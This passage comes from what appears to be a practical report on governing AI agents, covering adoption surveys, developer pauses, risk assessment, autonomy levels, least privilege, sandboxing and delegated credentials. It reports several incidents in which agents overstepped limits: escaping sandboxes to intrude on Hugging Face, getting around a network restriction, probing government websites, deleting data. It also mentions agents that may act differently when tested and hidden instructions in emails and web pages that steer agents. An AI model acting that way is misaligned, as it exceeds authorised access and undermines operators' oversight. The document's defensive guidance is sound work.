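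Another security company, Flashpoint, found similar caution in October. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool*, a quarter of security teams were actively using agents in their defences, 20% were running closed pilots and 20% had no plans to try them. Their worries included wrong decisions, leaked data and cost. One respondent said, "An agent that's confidently wrong is worse than one that's slow." Security teams deal with failures every day, though, so they may be more cautious than colleagues in other departments, such as marketing.

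In other surveys, companies seem to be giving agents more authority. Illumio, which sells software for containing network breaches, surveyed 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* reports that 70% said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year ago, and 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. The second question covered AI tools in general, so some of the 62% may have been thinking of chatbots.

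The 70% figure doesn't measure how important the newly delegated actions were. An agent that no longer needs permission to reschedule a meeting would count. Another answer in the same survey is a better guide. Roughly three in ten organisations said they would let an agent run a security investigation or change a production environment (the live system that customers or staff depend on) with nobody checking its work. Most organisations evidently still limit agents to less than that.

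Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports a similar pattern in a larger survey. Over half of the 3,600 decision-makers said their AI could act on its own, and 87% reported a gap in how their organisation approves and controls it.

Companies that intend to confine agents to low-stakes work may also fail to do so because they give the agents too much access. For example, an agent meant only to issue refunds could do much more with an administrator's account in the payment system. In EMA's survey, 94% of leaders were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% said they limited access to what the task required, known as least privilege. Another 38.1% gave agents broad standing access that they reviewed only periodically, and nearly 11% gave an agent all the permissions of whoever deployed it.

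Netskope (2026) found that agents could write to collaboration tools at 53% of respondents' organisations. Salt Labs, the research arm of a security vendor, surveyed more than 380 security and technology professionals. According to ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own*, about half confirmed or suspected that an agent had taken an unintended or unauthorised action in the past year. More than four in ten of those, or roughly one in five respondents, said an agent had modified or deleted data.

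Concern about risk seems to influence which jobs companies give to agents, but it has a weaker effect on what those agents can access. Researchers could test this directly by asking companies which tasks they considered and ruled out, and whether a particular safeguard would change their minds.

### Who paid for the figures

Security vendors paid for most of these surveys, and nearly all respondents to the vendor-funded ones work in IT or security. The percentages also can't be compared directly across surveys because the questions are worded too differently.

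| Survey | Sponsor | Respondents and date | Subject of the main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, on AI trust | McKinsey, a consultancy | About 500 organisations; December 2025 to January 2026 | Barriers to fully scaling agents |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | McKinsey | 1,719 people at all levels; May to June 2026 | Extent of agent use in each business function |
| EMA | Cequence Security, a security vendor | 202 IT and security leaders; published August 2026 | Agent deployment, access and incidents |
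| Illumio | Illumio, a security vendor | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers; date not stated | Actions that AI can now take without human approval |
| Apono | Apono, a security vendor | 250 senior cybersecurity professionals; December 2025 | Whether security concerns had slowed, narrowed or added reviews to projects |
| Strike48 | Strike48, a vendor of security agents | 100 cybersecurity leaders; published May 2026 | Willingness to automate security tasks |

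A security vendor can benefit from either answer. It can tell companies that deploy agents recklessly that they need protection, and tell companies held back by fear that protection will let them move faster. Apono's figures support the second pitch and Illumio's support the first, so their disagreement doesn't show that the sponsors' interests cancel out. McKinsey also sells advice on adopting AI and managing its risks.

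Survey results can depend heavily on who is asked and how the questions are worded. EMA reports that agents had acted outside their intended scope at 65% of organisations, and Salt Labs puts the comparable figure at about 50%, including suspected cases. In McKinsey's trust survey, only about 8% of organisations reported an AI-related incident. EMA's total includes 36% with near misses, but the remaining 29%, with measurable harm, is still more than three times McKinsey's figure. (SecureWorld describes the 36% and 29% as shares of the 65%, but they add up to 65%, so they must be shares of all respondents, as Mascellino reports.) Agents could have become much more troublesome between McKinsey's survey and EMA's, but differences in who answered and what they counted as an incident probably account for a good part of the gap.

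Several often-quoted figures concern AI in general or plans for the future. TechIntelPro's *Optro 2026 Risk Intelligence Report* (2026) reports that Optro, which sells risk and compliance software, found that 85% of organisations had integrated AI into core operations but only 25% had comprehensive visibility into how employees used it. These figures cover uses such as asking a chatbot to rewrite a memo, so they are weak evidence about agents. Deloitte found that 74% of respondents expected their companies to use agents at least moderately by 2027, while about 80% of organisations lacked mature governance for them. If those expectations are sincere, many companies do not regard weak controls as a reason to delay using agents.

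### Models that developers paused or withheld

Developers' decisions are easier to observe than their customers' motives, because the decisions have dates and sometimes stated reasons. After OpenAI traced the Hugging Face intrusion to its agents, it paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, Axios reported in August 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company also kept its largest planned run of this training on hold until August 28.

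The interruption was short. On September 3, OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, with wider access to follow. However, Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full hacking abilities. That restriction makes no difference to a retailer, but a security company that wanted an agent to look for weaknesses in its clients' networks would lose some of what it hoped to buy.

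Later that month, an agent in another training run got around a network restriction. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press linked the same pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Both accounts attribute the pause to the behaviour of agents, but they differ on which incidents prompted it.

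GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a developer withholding a system. On September 28, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the model's public release, planned for October, because in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users had authorised. That risk is specific to agents, and the account doesn't mention cost or weak demand, which complicate the evidence from customers.

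Anthropic and Meta took steps similar to OpenAI's. Anthropic said in August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, although he implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

It is much less clear that these decisions reduced the use of agents. When OpenAI announced its September pause, customers could still use its older models or its competitors' models, including Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had launched only days earlier. A retailer whose refund agent already works would lose little by waiting for the next model. Companies with jobs that existing models can't do are affected most, but nobody has counted how many such companies there are.

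Releasing GPT-6.1 Astra might also have set adoption back further. If an agent that exceeded its authority had caused a series of public accidents, some customers might have withdrawn agents that were working well. The shelved release is good evidence that risk delays supply, but we can't infer much from it about risk's overall effect on adoption, because we can't observe what would have happened if the model had been released. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI will resume the paused training only when it is confident that it has additional safeguards in place. How long the delay lasts therefore depends on how quickly the company can build them.

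## Choosing the tasks and the degree of autonomy

A company settles much of an agent's risk when it decides what job to give it. The decision takes six steps:

1. Describe the task, including what starts it and what counts as finished.
2. List everything the agent can read and everything it can change.
3. Ask what the worst plausible outcome is and whether anyone could reverse it.
4. Decide how much the agent may do before a person has to approve.
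5. Name the person who answers for the results.
6. Decide whether ordinary software would do the job better.

The last question can end the exercise, but it is hard to answer before the task is written down. Once the retailer has written down that a lost-parcel claim needs only an order number and the carrier's record, it may see that a web form would be enough.

### What the agent can do and what could go wrong

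The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (version 1.5, 2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), covers this stage in the first of its four parts, "assess and bound the risks upfront". It lists factors that make a failure worse, such as access to sensitive data, permission to change records as well as read them, and actions that are hard to reverse. Other factors make a failure more likely, including a complex task, freedom to plan how to do it, and an agent run by an outside vendor. Access to external systems is in both lists, because an agent can leak data through them and attackers can use them to reach the agent.

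*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) points out that, unlike the EU's AI Act, the framework does not sort uses into risk tiers. A company has to weigh the factors and decide for itself.

IMDA includes an example from Dayos, a business software company that replaced its IT help desk system with an agent. Dayos first rated each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles the lowest-risk tier, about 60% of requests, without an engineer. In the middle 30%, it diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. It doesn't work on the top 10%, which includes security changes.

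Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rate, and it sells the platform the agent runs on. Its rating of password resets also looks doubtful. It puts them in the lowest tier because it considers them fully reversible, but an impostor who obtains a reset can read someone's files before anyone reverses it.

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) sets out the Agentic Risk and Capability framework from GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency. The framework considers an agent's components and design separately from its capabilities, such as running code or altering permissions. Systems with more capabilities get stricter controls, and low-risk systems get lighter ones.

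Listing an agent's capabilities can expose a risk that a list of its tools would miss. If the retailer's agent has a database connection that can read orders, and someone gives that connection permission to edit accounts, the list of capabilities now includes editing accounts, but the list of tools stays the same.

### Setting the degree of autonomy

IMDA describes four degrees of human involvement, which in a refund job would look like this:

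| Degree | In a refund job |
|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | A clerk approves every action. |
| Agent and human collaborate | A clerk approves significant steps, such as payments, and can take over at any time. |
| Agent operates, human approves | A clerk approves only critical steps, such as payments above a set amount, and deals with failures. |
| Agent operates, human observes | Nobody approves anything in advance, though someone may check the records later. |

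The *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, also has four levels, called scopes. A scope 1 system can't change anything. In scope 2 a person approves each change, in scope 3 the agent acts by itself under supervision, and in scope 4 it can also start work unprompted. AWS puts an agent in scope 3 or higher if it can change anything without a person approving that specific action.

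The line between scopes 3 and 4 is harder to apply. *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (Huang, 2025) summarises scope 3 as autonomous work after a human starts it. A customer's email starts the refund agent, so its scope depends on whether the customer counts as that human. If not, the agent falls under scope 4, which AWS considers appropriate only for organisations with mature controls and monitoring.

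A single level of autonomy for the whole agent is often too coarse. *Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents*, a practitioner's checklist, sets autonomy separately for reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting. An agent might read mailboxes freely but need approval for each message it deletes. The checklist also suggests making actions recoverable to justify more autonomy, for example by having an agent disable old firewall rules instead of deleting them. The retailer could similarly hold each refund for a day so that a clerk could cancel it.

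### The owner and the alternatives

The owner should be someone who can judge whether the agent is doing the right job and can stop it. According to IMDA, PwC Singapore uses agents to draft research for internal reports, and a "use case owner" confirms that the use is appropriate and remains accountable for it. Other teams assess the risks, build the system and check its drafts. At the retailer, the head of customer service would be a better owner than the IT manager, who can tell whether the system is running but not whether a customer deserved a refund. *Tips for Leaders* recommends recording the owner's job title as well as the name, so that the duty passes to a successor.

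Owners also need to consider doing without an agent. IMDA notes that fixed, rule-based software serves some tasks better, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest reducing or eliminating low-value processes before automating them. Often it is best to combine an agent with rule-based software. The refund agent is useful because customers describe problems in their own words, but ordinary code can look up the price they paid and calculate the refund, so that the model can't turn $40 into $400.

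### Assessing the refund agent

The invented refund agent handles 2,000 requests a week, averaging $40 and never above $500 each. Suppose that the payment system sends refunds only to the card used for the order and applies the $20,000 daily cap. The assessment might then look like this:

| What it can do | Worst plausible outcome | Can the retailer reverse it? | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read customer email | Hidden instructions steer the agent. | Only before the agent acts on them | Acts alone |
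| Read the order database | The agent finds another customer's address and discloses it. | Not after disclosure | Acts alone, within the access limits the retailer sets |
| Issue refunds | It pays $500 on every request. | Partly, since some customers will return the money | Acts alone up to the daily cap, then stops |
| Send replies | A reply contains another customer's details. | No | Sends standard wording alone; a clerk approves anything else |

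The head of customer service owns the agent, and ordinary software calculates the payments. On these terms the retailer can reasonably go ahead.

The table gives the agent more freedom than IMDA's examples, which list payments and outgoing messages among the irreversible actions that may need human approval. Following those examples could mean 4,000 approvals a week for the retailer. It has a reason to be less strict, because each refund is small and the cap limits the total. A standard reply is also unlikely to include someone else's address.

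### Adding customers' bank details

Now suppose some customers want refunds by bank transfer, so the retailer considers letting the agent edit the bank details on their accounts. This changes the worst outcome, even though it looks like a small addition to the task. While refunds can go only to the original card, an impostor who talks the agent into a refund sends the money to the real customer. Once the agent can edit bank details, the impostor can get it to change the account number first and then collect the refund.

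The $500 limit still applies to each payment, but the false number stays on file and diverts later payments too. The retailer can restore the old number in seconds but probably can't recover the money. The real customer may not notice until an expected refund doesn't arrive.

Requiring a clerk's approval would help less than it seems to, because a clerk who sees only the same email has no better way of spotting an impostor than the agent has. Ordinary software is the better choice. The agent can send the customer a link to a page where they sign in, enter a code sent to their phone and type the new account number. The retailer should therefore keep the refund agent but not let it edit bank details.

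### How a score can hide a guess

Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, offer a way to put a number on such a decision. A team chooses the kinds of harm to consider, called dimensions, and the situations in which the agent might act, called contexts. It scores the action from 0 to 1 for each combination, then takes a weighted average:

γ = Σ_d u_d × (Σ_c p_c|d × s_c,d)

normalised γ = 100 × γ / Σ_d u_d

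Here s_c,d is the risk score for dimension d in context c, p_c|d is the weight of that context within the dimension, and u_d is the weight of the dimension. The context weights for each dimension add up to 1. Under the sample thresholds, the system automatically approves actions that score below 30, applies safeguards to those from 30 to 60, and refers those above 60 to a person.

Suppose the retailer scores the task of editing bank details. It guesses that one request in ten comes from an impostor and uses that fraction as the context weight. All the numbers in this example are invented.

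| Dimension | Weight | Score, genuine customer (0.9) | Score, impostor (0.1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money lost | 2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.19 |
| Privacy | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Difficulty of reversal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.18 |

The raw score is 2 × 0.19 + 0.27 + 0.18 = 0.83. Dividing by the total weight of 4 and multiplying by 100 gives about 21, which is low because the many harmless requests offset the dangerous ones. Under the sample thresholds, the agent could therefore edit bank details with no checks.

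Satta Chiris and Mishra anticipate this problem and also calculate how unevenly the risk is spread. This action scores about 50 on their 0-to-100 concentration scale. They recommend reviewing the outliers when the average is low but the spread is high. But they give no cut-off for a high spread, and a team that looks only at the average of 21 will miss the warning.

The score also depends heavily on the retailer's guess about how many requests come from impostors. If the retailer raised that guess from one in ten to three in ten, the score would rise to 37 and the action would need safeguards. At one in a thousand, the score would fall to 13, even though each successful fraud would do just as much damage. The weights are meant to measure importance, so another team could reasonably weight the impostor by seriousness instead of frequency and get a very different result.

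An AI model can supply the scores, which saves time but adds another source of error. Satta Chiris and Mishra acknowledge that a model's answer can change when the same question is worded differently. In their example, submitting someone's personal data to a website scores 0.58 on a scale of 0 to 1, so the agent pauses to confirm the email address and verify the user. At 0.60, the default rule would have blocked the submission. They don't test whether actions with higher scores cause more harm in practice, so there is little reason to trust such a fine distinction.

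A score still helps a team record its assumptions and compare similar actions. But the team should write down which inputs are guesses, try other plausible values, and decide separately about any outcome it could not tolerate even once.

### Should agents do only low-risk work?

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken strictly, this advice would rule out even the simpler refund agent, because customer emails contain personal data.

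The agencies argue that nobody can yet verify agents' safety well enough to rely on them for more. Security tests only partly reflect real use, small changes in wording can alter their results, and agents may behave differently when tested. Failures can also come from interactions between parts that each work properly alone. Until testing and standards improve, the agencies want organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. Under US guidance from October 2026, organisations should design controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026).

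IMDA, GovTech Singapore and AWS allow riskier uses with stronger safeguards. IMDA asks organisations to weigh the risks against the benefits and decide whether they can tolerate the risk that remains. The main argument for this approach is that an agent can help with important work without having the power to do much damage. IMDA gives the example of Bank of Singapore, whose agents read tax filings and other financial documents and draft memos on where a client's wealth came from. The documents are sensitive and a wrong conclusion could be serious, but the agents make no decisions about clients, and people check the drafts. If only low-risk uses were allowed, the bank would lose this help.

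Relying on people as the safeguard requires staff, though. In MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026), Ajay Phogat of US Customs and Border Protection said a human must always be in the loop, while Rudolf Rojas of the US Agriculture Department doubted that agencies had enough staff to involve a person at every step.

The two sides are closer than their main advice suggests. The six cyber agencies also recommend human approval for high-impact actions, which would rarely be needed if agents did only low-risk work. IMDA advises against using OpenClaw in its standard form in systems that handle sensitive data or financial transactions. The agencies do not define "low-risk", and much of the disagreement depends on whether the term describes a task before or after the company adds safeguards.

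Neither side has published a comparison of how companies fared under each approach. The case for stronger safeguards is most convincing when the safeguard works regardless of what the agent does. The retailer's payment cap does, so it largely answers the agencies' objection for payments. But the cap doesn't stop the agent from disclosing personal data, so the objection still holds there. Bengio and colleagues add that some safeguards are well established, while those for systems of several agents are still a research problem. A company that can't test its own controls would do better to follow the agencies' advice.

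### Agents that nobody registered

Even a careful assessment misses agents that nobody submits for it. A marketing employee might connect an AI assistant to the retailer's customer mailbox to summarise complaints, without realising that the assistant can also send email. A software supplier might add an agent to a product the retailer already uses. IMDA calls the uncontrolled spread of agents "agent sprawl" and recommends keeping a central catalogue of every agent and its permissions.

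The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners go further, recommending that organisations regularly check the agents actually running against the register and deny access to any that aren't on it. This matters because employees who skip the assessment will probably skip the register too. Agents built into suppliers' software also need a default rule. According to IMDA, the drug company MSD confines such agents to the supplier's software unless MSD decides otherwise.

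The refund agent's entry in the register should contain the answers to all six questions and a date for reviewing them. *Tips for Leaders* suggests that permission to act without approval should expire on a set date, after which the agent needs approval for each action until the owner renews the permission. The retailer should check agents' permissions as well as their names against the register. If an administrator later lets the refund agent edit bank details, the agent will still be in the register, but its assessment will be out of date.

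## Limiting what the agent can reach, and under whose identity

The retailer's assessment assumed that the refund agent could pay only the card used for the order and couldn't edit anyone's bank details. That assumption holds only if the agent's access is restricted to match. Most guidance on agents starts with least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its current task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it.

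### Access for one task at a time

Companies usually set staff permissions by job. A customer service clerk can open any order, because any customer might call. An agent can work with much less, because software can let it open one order when a request arrives and remove that access afterwards. Bengio and colleagues advise agent developers to tie permissions to the current task rather than to the agent, which would leave an idle agent with access to almost nothing.

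Suppose a customer emails the retailer about a broken lamp. Ordinary software matches the sender's address to an order and gives the agent access to that order alone. Each time the agent calls a tool, the tool checks whether the permission is still valid. Access ends when the agent closes the request, or after 15 minutes if the request is still open. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that credentials expire when the job ends, and that any extra rights be removed as soon as the sub-task that needed them is finished.

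Some limits have to apply across multiple actions. A $500 limit on each refund does little good if the agent can refund the same lamp ten times, so the payment system should also refuse a second refund on the same item. That rule would also stop accidental double payments.

A rate limit restricts how quickly an agent can reach its spending limit. At its normal speed, a malfunctioning refund agent would take over three hours to reach the $20,000 daily cap. An agent stuck in a loop, or a thief using its credential, could reach it in seconds by sending forty $500 refunds. If the payment system allowed only one refund every two minutes, those forty refunds would take 78 minutes, which gives someone a chance to notice. Genuine requests arrive about every five minutes, so the limit would seldom delay one for long. The retailer should also apply the cap to any rolling 24-hour period. If the total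 resets at midnight, a fault that starts late in the evening can use up two days' allowance in one night.

The retailer can either forbid actions outside the agent's permissions or require fresh authorisation for them. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* makes this distinction. The retailer would forbid the agent to edit bank details, and enforce this by never giving it a credential that can. A $20 goodwill payment on top of a refund could instead require a clerk's approval. That approval should cover only the one payment and then lapse, because permanently raising the agent's limit would let every later request use the higher limit.

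### Why the rule belongs outside the model

The retailer could write "never refund more than $500" in the agent's instructions. The model would read this along with the customer's email and everything else in the run. The instruction would make a larger refund less likely, but not impossible. At 2,000 requests a week, an agent that followed it 99.9% of the time would still break it about twice a week. A fraudster can also write an email designed to make the model ignore the instruction.

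The payment system can apply the same rule with a line of ordinary code that compares the amount with 500. The email is not an input to that code, so its text cannot change the result, and the code applies the rule the same way to every request. If Replit's agent had lacked permission to delete its customer's database, the model could have made the same decision, but the command would have failed with an error message.

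The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) now recommends separating what an agent is permitted to do from what it decides to try, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. The article quotes NIST as saying that "guardrails alone are insufficient".

Outside rules can only cover conditions that software can check. The payment system can check whether a refund exceeds $500, but not whether the lamp was broken, so the agent can still pay false claims within the limit. The rules also have to cover every route to the same result. If the agent can issue store credit through another system, a limit on card refunds won't stop it from giving away money.

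An agent may get around its limits without anyone attacking it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, published in August 2026, warns that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may exploit a software flaw or use a forgotten credential to get more access. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got out of their sandboxes through previously unknown flaws. Limits enforced outside the model are therefore only as dependable as the software that enforces them, though that software is usually much easier to test than a model.

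### Sandboxes for files and networks

Permissions on individual tools work well for an agent with four or five tools. A coding agent is harder to restrict this way because it can run almost any command on a computer, including programs it has just written. Developers therefore put a boundary around the whole environment in which the agent runs.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes such a boundary for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, Claude Code can read files but has to ask before it changes one or runs most commands. With the sandbox on, it can work without asking inside the current project folder, and it can connect only to approved servers. The operating system enforces both limits, including on any program that the agent's commands start. If the agent tries to reach something outside these limits, the user is notified and can allow or refuse access.

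A sandbox needs to restrict both files and network access, because either limit fails without the other. Suppose the agent has read a web page with hidden instructions to steal passwords. If the sandbox restricts files but leaves the network open, the agent can send out any secret it can read. If the sandbox restricts the network but leaves files open, the agent can change the system files that confine it and then connect to any server.

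In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%. A programmer who used to see 100 prompts would now see 16, which saves a lot of time and may lead them to read each prompt more carefully. But the figure comes from the company that makes the product, and it measures interruptions rather than how much harm the sandbox prevented.

According to Bengio and colleagues, the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in February 2026, describes similar limits: its agents have no network access by default and can edit files only in the active workspace. In the cloud, they run in containers, which are isolated environments on a shared machine. On a user's computer, the operating system enforces the limits. Turning the network off is safer than allowing access only to approved servers, but the agent then can't download a missing software package until someone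 gives it access.

Some agents have no boundary unless the user builds one. Bengio and colleagues cite a warning from Huawei Cloud about OpenClaw, the program behind the gym booking. OpenClaw runs directly on the user's machine with the user's permissions, so an attacker who takes over the agent also takes over the machine.

Anthropic claims in its announcement that even a successful prompt injection is "fully isolated". It is more cautious, and more convincing, in its product documentation, which explains that the built-in sandbox covers only the commands that Claude Code runs. Claude Code's file-editing tools and connections to outside services still run directly on the computer unless the user puts the whole program in a container or virtual machine. Data can also leak through any approved server, and an agent that can write to the project folder can damage the project.

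Secrets are safest when they are kept outside the sandbox. In the web version of Claude Code, the agent holds only a limited credential for the user's code repository, which it presents to a separate program called a proxy. The proxy checks that the agent is changing only the branch it is supposed to change, then attaches the real credential, which the agent never holds, and forwards the request. The retailer could protect its payment system the same way, so a hijacked refund agent would have no payment key to give away.

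### Why an agent should not log in as its user

The quickest way to give an agent access is to let it use a person's login. NIST reports that this has become common at home and at work. It is convenient because the agent can open everything the person can, but most tasks require far less access.

A shared login also makes it hard to establish who did what. If the refund agent used a clerk's account and paid a false claim, the payment system would record the clerk's name. If the clerk denied making the payment, the retailer couldn't tell from that record whether the denial was true. Banks and hospitals can't accept that doubt, since they may have to prove who authorised a transfer or opened a patient's file. Stopping the agent would also be awkward, because the retailer would have to change the clerk's password, which would lock out the clerk too.

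Many companies instead give the agent an API key, a string of characters that gives any program presenting it access to a service. The agent then doesn't have to borrow a person's account, but NIST points out that the key doesn't prove who is using it. Keys often work for months and allow everything the service can do. People also leave them in configuration files and logs, where others can find them.

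NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, linked to the person or system that operates it. The retailer could then see that the refund agent made a payment, and on whose authority.

### Acting on someone's behalf

In *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (October 2025), the OpenID Foundation, which develops sign-in standards, argued that agents should stop acting as if they were their users. According to Bengio and colleagues' summary, an agent should instead prove both who it is and what someone has allowed it to do. This is called "on behalf of" delegation, and it usually builds on OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets people sign in to other websites with a Google account without giving those websites their Google password.

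At the retailer, it could work like this:

1. The retailer registers the refund agent with its identity provider, the system that checks who employees are when they sign in. The agent gets its own key.
2. The head of customer service, who owns the agent, authorises it to act for the department within a written list of permissions.
3. When a request arrives, the agent uses its key to ask the identity provider for a token, a short-lived credential for that job.
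4. The identity provider checks the registration and the owner's authorisation, then issues a signed token.
5. The agent presents the token to the payment system. The payment system checks the signature, the expiry time and whether the token covers this payment, and then applies its own limits.

In plain words, a token might read: "The refund agent, acting for the head of customer service, may refund order 1182 through the payment system, up to $40, until 14:15." The agent can't raise the $40 limit to $400, because the signature would no longer match. The token works only on the payment system, so the agent can't use it on the order database. Older OAuth permissions are often as broad as "may issue refunds". NIST says a newer extension, Rich Authorization Requests, was designed to allow the detail in this example.

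An attacker can still steal a token like this. NIST recommends methods that make the caller prove it also holds a matching secret key, so a copied token is useless by itself. According to Bengio and colleagues, Google Cloud ties an agent's credentials to the environment where the agent runs.

Identifying the person behind a request also prevents people from using an agent to do things they aren't allowed to do themselves. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that installs software updates and can write to any file. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. If the agent had to present a token naming the requester, the firewall could check that person's permissions and refuse the deletion. An agent acting for someone should be able to do only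 what both it and that person are permitted to do.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, another paper that Bengio and colleagues discuss, proposes extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, a related sign-in standard, with credentials specific to agents and a way to turn permissions written in ordinary language into rules that software can check. Bengio and colleagues say this shows that the approach is feasible on the existing web. But ordinary language can be ambiguous. If a manager writes "refund small items freely", someone has to decide whether a $90 lamp is small. A person should read the resulting rule before it takes effect, which is far less work than checking every refund.

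Delegation is harder when the agent and the service belong to different parties. If a shopper gives an agent their password for an online shop, the shop may not be able to tell that it is dealing with an agent. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests so that the receiving site can confirm where they came from. The signature identifies the agent, but it doesn't prove that the shopper wanted to buy anything. NIST says work on credentials that link agents to the consumers who use them is still at an early stage.

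### Withdrawing a credential

The retailer can stop the refund agent from getting new tokens by telling the identity provider to cancel its registration. Tokens the agent already holds may keep working until they expire, because many services check only the signature and the expiry time. This matters little if each token covers one job. The leftover token for order 1182 could pay out $40 at most and would expire within 15 minutes. An API key that covers all refunds would keep working until someone canceled it.

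A service can close even this gap by checking with a central system on every request, as the six agencies recommend. But each check takes time, and if the central system fails, every agent that depends on it stops. The retailer could reasonably require the check for refunds and skip it for parcel tracking.

A company should also decide in advance which events end an agent's authority. Bengio and colleagues raise the case of an agent that keeps running after the user session that authorised it has ended. If the head of customer service leaves, the agent's authority should lapse until the successor renews it. Bengio and colleagues also advise deployers to re-verify an agent's credentials when the underlying model changes. The retailer approved its agent based on how one model behaved, and a new model may behave differently.

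Standards for agent identity and access are unfinished. The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), part of NIST, opened its project on the subject in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NCCoE, 2026). The paper asked questions as basic as what counts as strong authentication for an agent and how to issue, update and revoke its keys. It drew more than 600 responses. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

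On October 27, NIST published ten principles for systems that manage agents' identities, set out by Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. According to Biometric Update, they call for access that is minimal, temporary and revocable, and for an identity that people can trace back to whoever launched the agent. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet every principle. The centre plans demonstrations and a practice guide, but the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists its status as soliciting comments. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that federal agencies must now use for AI.)

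A company doesn't have to wait for the guide, because NIST says organisations can already use existing standards to issue short-lived tokens with narrow permissions. The systems that receive these tokens may be the harder problem. In its reply to a NIST consultation, the OpenID Foundation (2026) described a gap between the fine-grained control people expect and what organisations have put in place. If the retailer's payment system accepts only one all-purpose key, the retailer can keep that key in a proxy that checks the tokens.

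### The refund agent's permissions

The invented refund agent handles 2,000 requests a week, averaging $40 and never above $500 each. Its full list of permissions might look like this:

| Action | What the agent may do | What enforces the limit | Anything beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read email | Read the message that opened the request and earlier messages in the same exchange | Mail system | Refused |
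| Read orders | See orders placed from the sender's address, without card numbers | Order database | A clerk takes over |
| Track a parcel | Look up that order's tracking number on the carrier's website | Network proxy | Refused |
| Issue a refund | Refund each item once, to the original card, for the amount that ordinary software calculates, up to $500 | Payment system | A clerk decides |
| Issue many refunds | Pay one refund every two minutes, up to the $20,000 daily cap | Payment system | Early payments wait; at the cap, refunds stop and the owner gets an alert |
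| Send a reply | Send standard wording to the address on the order | Mail system | A clerk approves the message |
| Do anything else, such as editing accounts, deleting records, paying suppliers, starting other agents or changing its own permissions | Nothing | The agent has no credential for it | Refused |

Access to a customer's data ends when the request closes, or after 15 minutes. The whole list expires after three months unless the head of customer service renews it.

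These limits also partly protect customers' privacy. A hijacked agent can see only the orders of the customer it is dealing with, and it needs a clerk's approval to write to anyone else. The protection depends on the agent starting each request without notes from earlier ones, since it could otherwise pass on another customer's details. It also fails if a criminal has taken over the customer's mailbox.

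### What tight limits cost

The retailer can write a short list because refunds are repetitive. The access an agent will need for an open-ended task is much harder to predict. Someone who asks an agent to find out why sales fell in March can't know beforehand whether it will need the price history, the staff rota or the weather. NIST notes that agents often need new data sources or tools partway through a job, and that they may try several routes to the same goal. A company can let the agent ask for access each time, but people who get too many requests start approving them without reading them. Giving the agent broad access at the start avoids the interruptions but removes most of the protection. For work like this, it may be better to let the agent read widely within a sandbox and keep it from changing or sending anything.

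Narrow limits also block legitimate work. Some customers will write from an address that isn't on their order, perhaps because the lamp was a gift. If this happens in 5% of requests, clerks handle an extra 100 a week, which takes ten hours at six minutes each. The retailer can probably spare the time, but at a company with messier records, the agent might hand back half its work.

People respond to such problems by making exceptions. After Christmas, refunds might triple to about $34,000 a day and hit the cap every afternoon. A manager could raise the cap to $50,000 for January and still not have lowered it by June, because people rarely complain when a limit is too high. NIST calls this gradual build-up of access "entitlements creep", and it was a problem with human staff long before agents. In the agencies' procurement scenario, the company makes the same mistake by checking the agent's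 permissions only when it first deploys the agent.

The best remedy is to give the exception an end date in the system that enforces it. The manager would enter the $50,000 cap with an expiry of January 31, and on February 1 the payment system would automatically return to $20,000. If refunds were still high, the manager would hear about it that afternoon and could ask the agent's owner for another month.

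## Protecting the agent from planted instructions and compromised tools

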